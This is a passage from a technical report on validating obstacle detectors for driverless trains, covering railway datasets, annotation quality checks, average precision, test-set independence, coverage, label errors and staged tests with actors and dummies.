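Deutsche Bahn's dataset has 2.0 million annotations of catenary poles (the masts that carry the overhead line), 1.45 million of people and 225 of wheelchairs. A single wheelchair recorded by three sensors at ten frames a second would produce 225 annotations in 7.5 seconds. OSDaR23's labelling rules cover wheelchairs, but its published counts include none. It has 79 annotations of drag shoes and 14 of motorcycles.

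Recording more footage of the same kind would add wheelchair annotations very slowly. At the same rate, Deutsche Bahn would need 147 hours of recordings to obtain 22,500 of them. Labelling everything in those recordings would produce 705 million annotations, which would take about 97 years at the labelling company understandAI's peak rate of 140,000 a week. In practice, developers would label only the parts that show wheelchairs, but someone would still have to record the 147 hours and search them for those parts.

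The problem also affects road data. Kroth and colleagues checked the nuScenes routes on a map and found that the dataset's 1,000 scenes included only four roundabouts. They found 33 roundabouts that trucks can use within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt.

Even the large number of people in the railway datasets is misleading, because most of them are where they should be. The detector has to recognise a person on the track, perhaps lying down and several hundred metres away. The survey of Serbian drivers showed that collisions and near misses are rare, so 88 minutes of ordinary service would almost certainly contain none. Recording teams therefore stage some scenes, as the OSDaR23 team did with flames and smoke, or use simulation.

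### Labelling and checking

Deutsche Bahn's annotators first drew three-dimensional boxes around the objects in the lidar data. Software then projected these boxes onto the camera and radar images, and people checked and corrected the results. This method saves much work because one box yields labels for several sensors. It helps least with distant objects. If the lidar registers nothing from a person 600 m away, there is no box to project, and an annotator has to notice the person in the camera image.

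Diotallevi and colleagues describe five stages of quality control. The project team checked the raw recordings for faults such as poor sensor calibration, tested each new version of the labelling rules on samples, ran automatic checks while the annotators worked, and inspected the data before delivery. Deutsche Bahn then reviewed a random sample of about 5%.

A sample of this size gives a good estimate of the average error rate. It would contain about 350,000 annotations, including about 3,500 errors if 1% of all labels were wrong. But it would contain only about 11 of the 225 wheelchair annotations, and any single error has a 95% chance of being left out. Diotallevi and colleagues report no error rate for the finished dataset. A few wrong labels do little harm among millions of training examples, but they matter much more in a test set used to show a miss probability of about one in a million.

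R2DATO has proposed more systematic checks for its Data Factory, a shared system for recording, labelling and storing railway data and training networks on it. Deutsche Bahn runs the existing facility, which has 5 petabytes of storage and two computing clusters. In D7.4, Neumaier and colleagues suggest checking that the boxes for one object agree between sensors and that the object keeps the same identity from frame to frame. They also suggest running an existing detector over the images and reviewing every disagreement with the annotators. This review would catch many careless mistakes, but not a person whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked.

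Another proposed rule would flag any pedestrian label in the lidar data with a height outside the range of 1.4 to 2.0 m. This would include small children and people lying on the track. Reviewers would have to take care not to remove these labels, which are some of the most valuable in the dataset.

D7.4 presents these checks as recommendations that the project had not yet put into practice. The open dataset followed in June 2026, and Neumaier and colleagues do not claim in D7.6 that it has gone through all these checks. The release has eight real scenes and four simulated ones. Its documentation gives a total of about 207 frames for the real scenes, but elsewhere counts 240 frames from Deutsche Bahn and 101 from the French railway SNCF. The project also left the French images out of its evaluation because the two companies' labelling methods differed too much.

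Deutsche Bahn now keeps its label files under version control, as programmers do with code. *A GitOps-Driven Annotation Catalog for Fully Automatic Railway Operations* (Köppel, Cronauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue that rejects files with missing or invalid descriptions and records every change. An auditor could use this record to find out which version of the labels a detector was trained on. The automatic checks cover the form of the files and cannot check whether a box really contains a person.

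### What average precision measures

Researchers usually compare detectors by their average precision. To calculate it, they first decide which detections are correct. They commonly accept a detection if the area its box shares with the labelled box is at least half the total area that the two boxes cover.

They then calculate precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. *D7.5* (Neumaier, Eiselein and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 100 pedestrians, in which the detector reports 90 and 80 of those reports are correct. Its precision is 80/90, or 0.89, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. Average precision summarises both across all detection thresholds, as the area under the precision-recall curve.

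Suppose the test images show four people and the detector reports five boxes. From highest score to lowest, the boxes are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. The detector's precision is 1/1 when it finds the first person, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 0.69, which researchers often write as 69. The detector missed 25% of the people, so subtracting the average precision from 100 does not give the percentage missed.

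Average precision differs from the miss rate per encounter in several other ways. It covers all detection thresholds, while a train runs with one fixed threshold. It also counts a passenger on a platform the same as a trespasser between the rails, and it depends on exactly where the detector places the box. At 800 m, the camera from the earlier braking example shows a person as a patch of about 5 by 17 pixels. If the box is the right size but 2 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is only 0.43, and the benchmark counts both a miss and a false alarm, although the train might have braked correctly. For a person ten times as large in the image, the same error would leave an overlap of 0.92.

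The largest difference is that an encounter consists of many frames. Suppose a detector misses a person in 30% of frames, and the train has ten frames in which to react. If the misses were independent, the detector would miss the person in all ten frames about 6 times in a million. If it missed the same people in every frame, it would miss 30% of people entirely. The real figure lies somewhere between these extremes and can't be determined from average precision.

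### What railway images add

RAIL-BENCH is the first public benchmark for railway perception. Its object detection task uses 2,500 images: 1,500 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. Each set covers different places. Bätz and colleagues picked the images by hand from OSDaR23, OSDaR26, unpublished recordings and YouTube videos, and favoured complex scenes because neighbouring frames are so similar. They keep the test labels secret. Karlsruhe Institute of Technology hosts the benchmark and opened all its tasks to outside submissions in June 2026.

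Bätz and colleagues took two detectors already trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on the railway images. They also tested YOLOv8L-World, an open-vocabulary detector that looks for whatever a written phrase describes, without any railway training. The table gives average precision at an overlap of 0.5.

| Class | YOLOv8L-World, phrases only | DINO-DETR before fine-tuning | DINO-DETR after fine-tuning |
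|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 43.5 | 54.5 | 71.2 |
| Road vehicle | 21.2 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| Bicycle | 8.4 | 11.2 | 15.3 |
| Train | 34.9 | 34.7 | 48.4 |
| Signal | 7.0 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| Catenary pole | 3.5 | 0.0 | 51.7 |

The gain for catenary poles is unsurprising, since COCO has no such class. The gains for people and road vehicles are better evidence of a domain gap, because COCO has many examples of both. Bätz and colleagues attribute these gains to the different visual conditions on railways. Viewpoint is one likely cause. Kroth and colleagues note that the higher sensor positions on trucks and trams can make networks trained on images from cars less reliable.

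Fine-tuning raised the other detector's score for people from 45.4 to 58.7 but lowered its score for bicycles from 6.9 to 4.4. That detector was YOLO11L. The fine-tuned DINO-DETR still had difficulty with small and partly hidden objects. Averaged over all seven classes and a range of stricter overlap requirements, it scored 39.6 on large, mostly visible objects and 20.8 when the test included objects of every size. None of the seven classes covers animals, fallen trees or rocks, so the test leaves out much of what an obstacle detector must find.

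R2DATO's training experiments in D7.5 were less encouraging. Neumaier and colleagues fine-tuned an older detector, Faster R-CNN, on 38 of OSDaR23's 45 sequences. This nearly tripled its average precision for people and trains on the other seven, at an overlap of 0.75. They then tested both versions on new Deutsche Bahn recordings, mostly of platforms and partly at night. For people, at an overlap of 0.5, fine-tuning lowered the score from 61.7 to 43.7. For trains, it raised the score from 0 to 7.7.

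The fine-tuned detector missed more people, and its score for them fell by 18 points, probably because it had adapted to OSDaR23's few places and camera settings. Neumaier and colleagues call this a slight trade-off and suggest that COCO already contained enough people, but a fall of 18 points is not slight. D7.5 nevertheless describes the gains on the original datasets as "irrefutable evidence" that generic detectors are insufficient for automated trains. They may well be insufficient, but the generic detector did better than the fine-tuned one at detecting people in the new recordings.

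A second version, fine-tuned on RailGoerl24, performed about as well as the original on the new recordings. It scored 59.6 for people at a required overlap of 0.5, slightly below the original, but did better when more overlap was required. The recordings show so few different people that a two-point difference is weak evidence that either version is better.

RAIL-BENCH's training images were more varied than OSDaR23's, which may explain why fine-tuning on them worked better. But its test images, though from different places, came from the same sources as its training images, which could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to test the RAIL-BENCH detectors on recordings from an unrelated railway.

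The detectors in D7.5 also fell far short of the range needed on mainline railways. On the new recordings, all versions scored zero for people who covered fewer than 1,024 pixels. With the camera from the braking example, a standing person falls below that size at about 220 m, little more than a quarter of the stopping distance at 120 km/h.

### Pretrained and open-vocabulary detectors

Pretraining on general images reduces the number of railway labels that developers need. DINO-DETR scored 54.5 for detecting people before it was trained on any of the benchmark's railway images, and training on only 1,500 of those images raised the score to 71.2. A network trained from scratch on so few images would be unlikely to score as high.

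The results give less support to the idea that a general model could work without any railway labels. YOLOv8L-World scored lower for detecting people than either COCO-trained detector did before fine-tuning. Prompted with the phrase "tall pole with overhead wires", it scored 3.5 for catenary poles, against 51.7 for the fine-tuned DINO-DETR. Its result also depended partly on railway labels, because Bätz and colleagues chose the phrases by experimenting on the training and validation images. But YOLO-World dates from January 2024, and a current model might do considerably better.

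An open-vocabulary detector can only look for obstacles that someone has thought to name, such as "mattress" or "fallen branch". A long list of phrases would cover more kinds of obstacle than RAIL-BENCH's seven classes, but each extra phrase could also trigger false alarms on an empty track.

Pretrained models may be most useful for finding training examples. An operator could run one over thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings and have annotators examine only the frames that might contain a wheelchair or a person lying down. This would cut the 97 years of labelling to a manageable amount. The model would tend to find the kinds of wheelchair it already recognises, though, so annotators would also need to check some of the frames in which it found nothing.

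## What makes a test set valid

The zero-failure rule turns a safety target into a number of trials. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions in which the train will run, and that the tester knows the correct answer to each one. Even a very large test set can violate these assumptions.

### Thirty frames of one person

A camera that records ten frames a second takes thirty frames of a person in three seconds. These frames are nearly identical, so the last 29 add little information about how well the detector finds other people.

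Statisticians express this loss as an effective sample size. A test set of N frames, with m frames from each encounter, is worth

n_eff = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. The correlation ρ describes how alike the results are within an encounter. It is 0 if a miss in one frame makes a miss in another no more likely, and 1 if the detector misses either every frame of an encounter or none. At ρ = 0.5, thirty frames of one person are worth 1.9 independent frames, and at ρ = 0.9 they are worth 1.1.

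Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculate in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a tester needs 367,702 obstacle images to measure a miss probability of about 4% with a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. This number is correct only if the images are independent. If they came from encounters of thirty frames each, and the correlation between frames of the same encounter (ρ) were 0.5, the tester would need 15.5 times as many, or 5.7 million. Peleska and colleagues call justifying independence "the crucial problem" of such a test. Choosing obstacles that look different to people does not solve this problem, because a network may respond the same way to objects that people would never confuse.

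The effective sample size describes how precisely a test measures the average miss rate per frame. It does not show how often the detector misses the same person in every frame. Suppose the detector misses people in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing a person in all thirty frames would be 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. Now suppose that 1% of people wear something the detector never recognises, and that it misses everyone else in 9.1% of frames, independently. The average is still 10%, and ρ is only 0.09, but the probability of missing a person in all thirty frames is now 1%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one such person, the test needs about 300 different people, however many frames it has of each.

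Developers can set a requirement for short sequences instead of single frames. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) lets a car's detector miss a pedestrian in at most one frame out of five, because the next component in the car ignores changes that last a single frame. If misses were independent from frame to frame, a detector with a 10% miss rate would break this rule in about 8% of five-frame sequences. If it missed the same tenth of people in every frame, it would break the rule in 10% of sequences. The two figures are similar, but in the second case the car would never detect those people. Gauerhof and colleagues did not yet have the software to test their own detector against the rule.

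Different encounters can also resemble each other, for example if they involve the same actor or platform. JAAD, the road dataset that Gauerhof and colleagues examined, covers five locations, and the vast majority of its videos come from one of them. The formula for the effective sample size still applies, with each location as a group.

### Separation from the training data

Test frames also have to be independent of the training frames. Otherwise leakage occurs, meaning the network learns something in training that helps it in the test but would not help it in service. An extreme case is splitting a video at random, so that one frame goes into the training set and the next, recorded a tenth of a second later, goes into the test set.

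In road datasets, training data often leaks into the test set because the recording cars return to the same streets. In NAVSIM, a benchmark for automated driving, 89.6% of the test samples lie within 4 m of a training sample, according to *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026). *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) examines networks that draw a map of the road from camera images. Their average precision fell by more than 35 points on the nuScenes dataset and by 12 points on the Argoverse 2 dataset when the training and test data came from separate areas. The networks had apparently learned to recognise a place and reproduce its map from memory.

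Obstacle detectors would probably lose less performance, because pedestrians change between visits while the road layout stays the same. But a detector can also memorise backgrounds. If it has learned that a particular mast is not a person, it will raise fewer false alarms in the test than on an unfamiliar line.

For a railway, the right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what the maker wants to claim. If the operational design domain is a single route, the train will pass the same masts every day, so a test on that route is fair as long as the people, days and seasons are not in the training set. If the maker claims that the detector works on other routes, the test data must come from routes that are absent from the training set.

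Developers can search for some leaks automatically. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that gives each image a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when the picture changes little, and compares the codes in the training and test sets. This should find neighbouring frames but is unlikely to find the same actor filmed from the other side.

A test set also becomes less valid with reuse. Suppose a maker has 20 versions of a detector, all exactly at the acceptable limit, and gives each one a zero-failure test at 95% confidence. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If they tend to miss different obstacles, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The problem gets worse if the developers retrain the network on the missed obstacles, because those obstacles then belong to the training set. The approval body can avoid this by keeping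 a fresh test set for the final version. That is practical for a few thousand encounters, but hardly for the 2.5 million that the freight-train target requires, especially if the maker wants to update the detector every few months.

### Rare conditions and their weights

A test measures the miss rate for the mix of conditions in the test set. If a tenth of the test encounters take place in fog but only a hundredth of those in service do, the result is too pessimistic. Testers nevertheless have good reason to include extra fog, since they would otherwise see too little of it to measure anything. They can correct the result afterwards by dividing the test set into strata, one for each condition, and weighting each stratum by its share of encounters in service:

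p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each w is the share of one stratum in service, and the p with the same number is the miss rate the tester measured in that stratum. The table shows an invented example.

| Condition | Share of encounters in service (w) | Encounters tested | Misses | Miss rate | Weighted miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Clear night | 9% | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.09% |
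| Fog | 1% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.10% |
| All | 100% | 3,000 | 111 | 3.7% | 0.28% |

Without weights, the tester would report a miss rate 13 times too high. The weights can be wrong, though. Weather records show how many hours of fog a line has, but people may cross the track more or less often in fog than in sunshine. If fog made up 3% of encounters, and the share on clear days fell to match, the overall miss rate would be 0.48%.

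Over-sampling fog gives a much better estimate of the miss rate in fog, but it does not make the overall estimate more precise. If the tester had drawn the 3,000 encounters in their natural proportions, the standard error of the overall rate would have been the same, just under 0.1 percentage points. Only about 30 encounters would have been in fog, and the detector would have missed perhaps three of them.

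Over-sampling difficult conditions weakens the claim that a zero-failure test can support about the overall miss rate. If the detector missed nothing in 3,000 encounters in natural proportions, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the overall miss rate is at most 0.1%. With 1,000 encounters in each condition, the tester could claim only that it is at most 0.27%, because clear days make up 90% of service and a miss rate of 0.3% on those days could have gone undetected. Testers therefore have to add the extra tests in difficult conditions to the ordinary ones.

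*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, points out that a test set with situations in their natural proportions may contain no rare critical cases, and that it probably shares the biases of the training set. For example, if the recording team worked only in summer, neither set has any snow.

### Combinations of conditions

Testers can look for such gaps by listing the attributes of the operational design domain and checking which combinations of them the test set contains. R2DATO's labels for people cover four attributes. Adding five distances, three light levels and four kinds of weather brings the total to seven attributes and 6,480 combinations. Full coverage requires at least one encounter with each combination. To show a miss rate below 1% in every combination at 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 encounters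 with each, or 1.9 million in total.

Pairwise coverage requires only that every pair of values, such as "lying" and "night", or "child" and "rain", occurs together somewhere in the test set. The seven attributes have 266 such pairs. Each encounter covers 21 of them, so fewer than 30 well-chosen encounters can cover them all. At least 20 are needed, because there are 20 ways to combine the five distances with the four levels of how much of the person is hidden.

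Pairwise testing suits faults that depend on one or two settings. A detector may well find people lying down by day and people standing at night, even at long range, but miss a person lying down at night 400 m away. A pairwise list of 30 encounters may not include that combination. Checking pairwise coverage helps catch careless omissions, but it gives almost no information about the miss rate.

A test set's validity also depends on which attributes and values are in the list, because a dataset can cover nearly every pair on a list and still lack a common kind of weather. Sahu and Carlan (2024) found this in RailSem19, as they report in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*. They trained a network to mark the railway track in images and checked the dataset against their list of labels. It covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs, but the only weather labels in the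 test images were sunny, rainy and cloudy. When they added artificial fog to the 1,000 test images, the average overlap between the areas that the network marked and the labelled areas fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Artificial sensor noise reduced it to less than 5%. The task was to find the track, not obstacles, and real fog may have a different effect.

Sahu and Carlan propose a four-step process, one round of which produced the fog data. The tester picks a measure of data quality, such as pairwise coverage, adds data if the test set falls short, checks whether the detector scores worse on the new data, and repeats the process with another measure. A worse score indicates that the new data contain difficult cases. In a second trial, with a network that recognises stop signs, artificial snow raised the miss rate from 3.3% to 32.6%.

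This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it makes the test set increasingly difficult compared with normal service. The miss rate on the resulting set can't be used to estimate the miss rate on the line unless the tester knows how common each added condition is and weights the results accordingly.

### Specifying and probing the data

Testers can use CV-HAZOP to draw up the attribute list. The method, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, adapts one that chemical engineers use to look for hazards in a plant. As Sahu and Carlan describe it, analysts go through the parts of a vision system and combine each parameter with a set of guide words. For example, combining the intensity of a light source with "more" leads to overexposed objects. On a railway, combining contrast with "less" could lead to a test case with a person in a dark coat at dusk. The method makes testers less likely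 to overlook conditions such as fog, but it doesn't give the frequency of each situation, so they still have to find the weights elsewhere.

Developers can also derive data requirements from the vehicle's task. Gauerhof and colleagues did this for a car that has to stop for pedestrians at British crossings by day. The car travels at up to 60 km/h and must recognise the pedestrians from 50 m away. The team wrote 14 requirements for the data, which cover the type of crossing, the camera position, the weather, the variety of pedestrians, the distances and the accuracy of the labels.

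The public dataset JAAD failed many of these requirements. It has no pelican crossings (a common British type with traffic lights), no fog, and no pedestrians who are running or have a disability. In most images the pedestrians are much closer than 50 m. Gauerhof and colleagues expected a public dataset to fall short, and checking JAAD against the requirements produced a specific list of recordings to make. But several requirements specify only a "sufficient range" of weather, people or distances, so the tester has to decide how much is enough.

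They also trained a detector on JAAD and measured its miss rate, averaged over a range of false alarm rates. The miss rate was 29% for all pedestrians more than 50 pixels tall. For fully visible pedestrians, it was 8% at heights of 100 to 200 pixels and 47% at 50 to 75 pixels. It reached 62% for small pedestrians who were more than three-quarters hidden. A single average over a test set full of nearby people would hide most of these misses.

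More surprisingly, the detector missed fewer small pedestrians in snow (39%) than overall. The snow in these images was on the ground, with none in the air. A tester who ticked off "snow" on a coverage list could easily conclude that the detector works in a snowstorm.

A network can detect a person correctly and still have a weakness, if it relies on a feature that will sometimes be absent. Burton and colleagues looked for such features inside a network that detects pedestrians. They selected ten of its internal outputs that responded mainly to the lower half of the body, then masked that half in 383 street images from Munich. Before masking, these outputs responded to the lower body in 80 to 85% of cases, and afterwards in 5 to 25%. The experiment measured internal responses, not missed detections, and other parts of the network may still recognise a person whose legs are hidden. Testers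 can nevertheless use the result to decide which pictures to add. On a railway, these would include people standing beyond a rise in the track.

### Errors in the labels

Suppose a test set has a million encounters with a person and the detector misses one person in 10,000, or 100 in total. A label error rate of 1% can hide this result in two ways.

Annotators may mark a person where there is nobody. If they do this in 10,000 further encounters and the detector correctly reports nothing, the tester counts 10,000 extra misses, bringing the total to 10,100. The measured miss rate is then 1%, when the true rate is 0.01%. The tester can correct this by having people review all the apparent misses, which is tedious but feasible.

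Overlooking people is a more dangerous annotation error. If the detector also misses a person whom the annotators did not label, the test does not count the miss. If annotators overlook 1% of people at random, only about one of the 100 misses disappears from the count. But annotators and detectors both have difficulty with distant people in dark clothing, so all 100 misses could be among the 10,000 people whom the annotators overlooked. The detector would then pass with a perfect score, and reviewing the apparent misses would not expose the error because there would be none to review.

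A second annotator reduces the number of overlooked pedestrians, but not by enough. If two people each overlook 1% of pedestrians independently, they both overlook one in 10,000, which is as large as the miss rate the test is supposed to measure. In practice they would both overlook more than that, because the same pedestrians are hard for both of them to see.

An error rate of 1% would be good by the standards of existing datasets. In KITTI, a widely used road dataset, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that at least 18% of the pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate. Many of these may be badly placed boxes, which matter less for a train than overlooked people. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) corrected 97 KITTI images by hand and added 430 boxes, of which 425 were for cars and only 3 for pedestrians. It also adjusted 42 pedestrian boxes. *Object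 Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that whether a label counts as missing or misplaced depends strongly on how much overlap the checker requires.

Software that searches for label errors does not yet solve the problem. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* reports that up to 66% of the errors in its tests remained undetected, and that careless annotators could introduce more errors than they removed.

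### The Bremen test for undiscovered classes

Coverage lists depend on human categories, but a network may group its inputs differently. Researchers at the University of Bremen therefore propose taking the categories from the network itself. Gleirscher and colleagues published the first version, and Peleska and colleagues developed it in more detail.

The group treats the trained network as a chain of mathematical functions, one for each layer, that maps an image to "obstacle" or "no obstacle". Two images belong to the same equivalence class if one can be changed gradually into the other without changing the network's answer along the way. The images that the network labels "obstacle" usually fall into several equivalence classes, because any gradual change from one class to another passes through images that the network labels "no obstacle".

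In the first version, the tester draws obstacle images from a database until every class has appeared at least once. If many of the images don't fit any class, the developers retrain the network with more examples, work out the new classes and start again.

The number of draws is a known problem in probability theory, the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. For classes with probabilities p₁ to pₗ, the average number is

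E = ∫₀^∞ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x))(1 − e^(−p₂x)) … (1 − e^(−pₗx))] dx

If ten classes are equally likely, a test set needs about 29 random draws on average to include each class at least once. The last missing class takes ten of those draws on average. If one class is much rarer than the others, the average total is close to the number of draws needed to find that class.

The later version also includes the network's errors. The tester sorts the known misses and false alarms into classes and estimates the probability that a random image falls into each one. The estimated probability of a miss is the sum of these probabilities over all classes of misses, plus an allowance for undiscovered classes. To be cautious, the tester assumes that every image in an undiscovered class is a miss.

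Peleska and colleagues illustrate the size of the test with invented figures. They assume ten types of obstacle, with at most two on the track at once, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, making 330 classes of errors in total. If misses make up 2% of images, each of the 165 classes of misses has a probability of about 0.00012. The formula then gives an average of 52,617 draws. Because this is only an average, they use batches of 90,000 images, which covered every class each time in their simulations. Five batches make 450,000 images and limit the probability of a miss to about 2.1% at 99.9% confidence. But half of the images in the example show an empty track, so this is about 4.2% of the images that contain an obstacle.

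To bound the probability of an undiscovered class, they add an imaginary class to the simulation. It appears in all five batches when its probability is 10⁻⁴, but in only four when its probability is 10⁻⁵. They conclude that a class absent from the whole test can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵. The zero-failure rule gives nearly the same bound without a simulation, since a class with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 1.1% chance of never appearing in 450,000 independent draws. The bound also applies to the combined probability of all undiscovered classes, provided that no new class appeared during the test.

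A probability of 10⁻⁵ per image is low enough for the Bremen design, in which each of several channels may miss about 4% of obstacles, but would not be for a single detector that has to meet the freight-train target.

The method improves on an ordinary coverage list because new classes can turn up during the test and show the tester that the list was incomplete. But so far the group has computed equivalence classes only for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The three classes per combination are an assumption, and a detector for large colour images could have many more. With 100 times as many classes and the same overall error rate, the average number of draws per batch would rise from about 53,000 to 9 million.

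The network's answers alone don't identify the misses either. If the network misses a person in a picture, it may keep answering "no obstacle" as the person is faded out step by step. Its answers are then the same for the missed person and the empty track. Peleska and colleagues use the labels to tell the two apart, so a person missing from the labels spoils this test as well.

The weakest assumption is that the database contains all real obstacles in their real proportions. The bound of 10⁻⁵ applies to images drawn at random from the database, and it applies to the railway only if this assumption holds. If the database has no picture of a mattress on the track, even a billion draws would not reveal the omission.

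In 2023, Peleska and colleagues wrote that no public dataset of real railway obstacles existed. They planned to continue with OSDaR23 and expected testers to need many artificially altered images even after larger datasets appeared. Altered copies of one picture form a group, like the frames of one encounter. If a tester created the 450,000 images by making 100 versions of each of 4,500 originals, any kind of obstacle missing from the originals would normally be missing from the copies too. If half of the originals showed an empty track, as in the example, only 2,250 would contain an obstacle. The test could then rule out only undiscovered classes that make up more than about one in 750 obstacles, even if the originals were a perfect random sample.

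## Staged tests with dummies, actors and human drivers

Trains in ordinary service rarely meet a person on the track, so testers have to stage such encounters. Staging also gives them reliable ground truth, because they know where they put the actor or dummy.

### Actors filmed from a departing train

*RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of the same name, which includes scenes staged at a rail test centre in Görlitz, Germany. A camera fixed to a locomotive filmed amateur actors on a single day, 24 April 2024. The scenes vary the actors' age, clothing, posture and number, and include pregnancy and walking disabilities. Some actors wore the obligatory warning jackets, others ordinary clothes, and one a kangaroo costume. Some scenes resemble suicides. European safety assessments count only accidents, but a detector has to find people whatever their intention.

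The team left the actors' faces unblurred because, if every person in a training set had a blurred face, the network could learn to detect blurred patches instead of people.

The locomotive always moved away from the actors for their safety, so they get smaller from frame to frame. This doesn't affect tests of a detector that judges each frame separately, but the footage can't be used to test how a detector that also uses changes between frames, such as an obstacle growing larger, would perform on a train moving forwards. Playing the footage backwards would make the train appear to approach the actors, but anyone walking would appear to walk backwards.

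The camera spread 1,920 pixels over a field of view of 85.7 degrees. At 800 m, a person half a metre wide would fill less than one pixel, compared with about five for the camera in the earlier braking example. RailGoerl24 can therefore test detection at short range but not at mainline stopping distances.

The dataset also covers only one season, one day's weather and one site's tracks and background, and it has no night scenes. The annotators labelled one frame for every 0.6 seconds of video, so the 12,205 frames cover about two hours. The 61 scenes share a site and a group of actors, so they provide less evidence than 61 independent encounters would. Tagiew and colleagues call the dataset ideal for evaluating detectors because earlier open datasets lacked cases such as a person lying on the track. It is a good test of whether a detector recognises such a person at all, but a miss rate measured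 on it applies only to the Görlitz site in that day's spring weather.

### The same car by day and by night

A vehicle can drive towards a dummy, and testers can repeat the same approach many times. Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports such tests, supervised by the US road safety agency, on eleven cars from model year 2020. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin with swinging arms. The mannequin crossed the road from either side, stood with its back to the car or moved away from it. The testers counted how often the car's collision warning sounded, but did not score the braking.

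The table gives the number of runs with a warning for four of the cars and for all eleven together.

| Car and mannequin | Day | Night, low beam | Night, high beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 4, crossing | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4, not crossing | 6 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 6 |
| Car 5, crossing | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Car 5, not crossing | 4 of 8 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Car 7, crossing | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 |
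| Car 7, not crossing | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 11 of 11 |
| Car 8, crossing | 10 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Car 8, not crossing | 8 of 8 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |
| All eleven cars | 174 of 190 | 102 of 152 | 159 of 191 |

Car 8 warned in all 18 daytime runs and in none of the 11 night runs with low beams. If the light had made no difference, the chance of all 11 failures falling on the 11 night runs would have been about 1 in 35 million. Car 7 did better at night with high beams than by day when tested with a mannequin that did not cross. Three other cars warned in every run or in all but one.

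Even 18 successes in 18 runs are weak evidence of a low miss rate. By the zero-failure rule, they show with 95% confidence only that the car misses this mannequin, in these conditions, at most 15% of the time. All 18 runs also used the same mannequin, so they don't show how reliably the car detects different people.

Hsu attributes the inconsistent results to the uncertainty of neural networks. The tests can't confirm this, because the headlights, the camera and the rule for sounding the warning also affect the results. Car 4 never warned of a crossing mannequin in 19 runs, which looks more like a fixed limitation than random error.

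A yes-or-no count also treats late warnings as successes. With low beams, car 11 warned of a running mannequin on average 0.06 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 0.7 m away. Tagiew's proposal to judge train detectors by the distance at which they detect an obstacle would avoid this mistake.

The conditions were otherwise easy, with good weather and nothing hiding the mannequin. Several owner's manuals warn that the system may fail to detect people who are carrying luggage, are shorter than about a metre or are not upright. Car 8's manual also lists darkness. A carmaker can put such limits in a manual because a driver is still watching the road, but the maker of a driverless train has to include children and people lying down in the requirements.

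### Dummies on a closed railway line

*A testing strategy to limit field tests* (Spenneberg, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for German trains. A locomotive pushes a flat wagon that carries the detection equipment in a container, with the sensors mounted in the same positions as on the future train. The test line in Spandau is a single 5 km track beside a loading yard, and its owner can easily close it to traffic. The team places dolls shaped like adults, children or animals on or near the track and drives towards them at different speeds.

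The site lacks some features of a main line, such as parallel tracks. This is a serious gap because a detector has to determine which track a person is on. The team therefore plans to use other sites too, possibly including a rail testbed in the Ore Mountains.

Tests at high speed need a long track. If the locomotive accelerates at 0.3 m/s², it needs 3.3 km to reach 160 km/h, and stopping at 0.7 m/s² takes another 1.4 km. Even if the line permitted that speed, only about 300 m of the 5 km would be left for running at it. A missed obstacle also does more damage at full speed. A soft doll may do little harm, but a real car or boulder could wreck the sensors or derail the train. Testers can replace heavy obstacles with light copies or pull them away at the last moment, but they have to check that neither the copy nor the pulling mechanism makes detection easier.

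A doll that looks like a person on camera may not resemble one in the readings of other sensors. A thermal infrared camera registers heat, and an unheated doll has roughly the temperature of its surroundings. Radar waves reflect well from the water in a human body but pass through most foam, so a foam doll needs added reflective material. A walking person's arms and legs also move at different speeds, which changes the radar echo. A doll that is harder to detect than a person makes the test too strict, and one that is easier to detect makes it too lenient. Testers could check for this by comparing the sensor readings from a doll and a person placed in turn at the same spot in front of a stationary train.

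Testers can't control the weather either. A site with dense fog for 1% of the year has about 88 hours of it. A team that staged an encounter every ten minutes throughout those hours would get about 530 a year. In practice it would get far fewer, because much of the fog would come at short notice or outside working hours.

Tests on the public network are even harder to arrange. According to Spenneberg and colleagues, they require a closed route, an authorised driver, an operations officer, a test supervisor and, in many cases, a permit. A train fitted with additional sensors usually needs a new safety assessment and approval before it can return to service. Their strategy therefore leaves these tests until the end, but they consider them essential because neither the test track nor the laboratory yet reproduces the real line well enough.

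### Measuring train drivers

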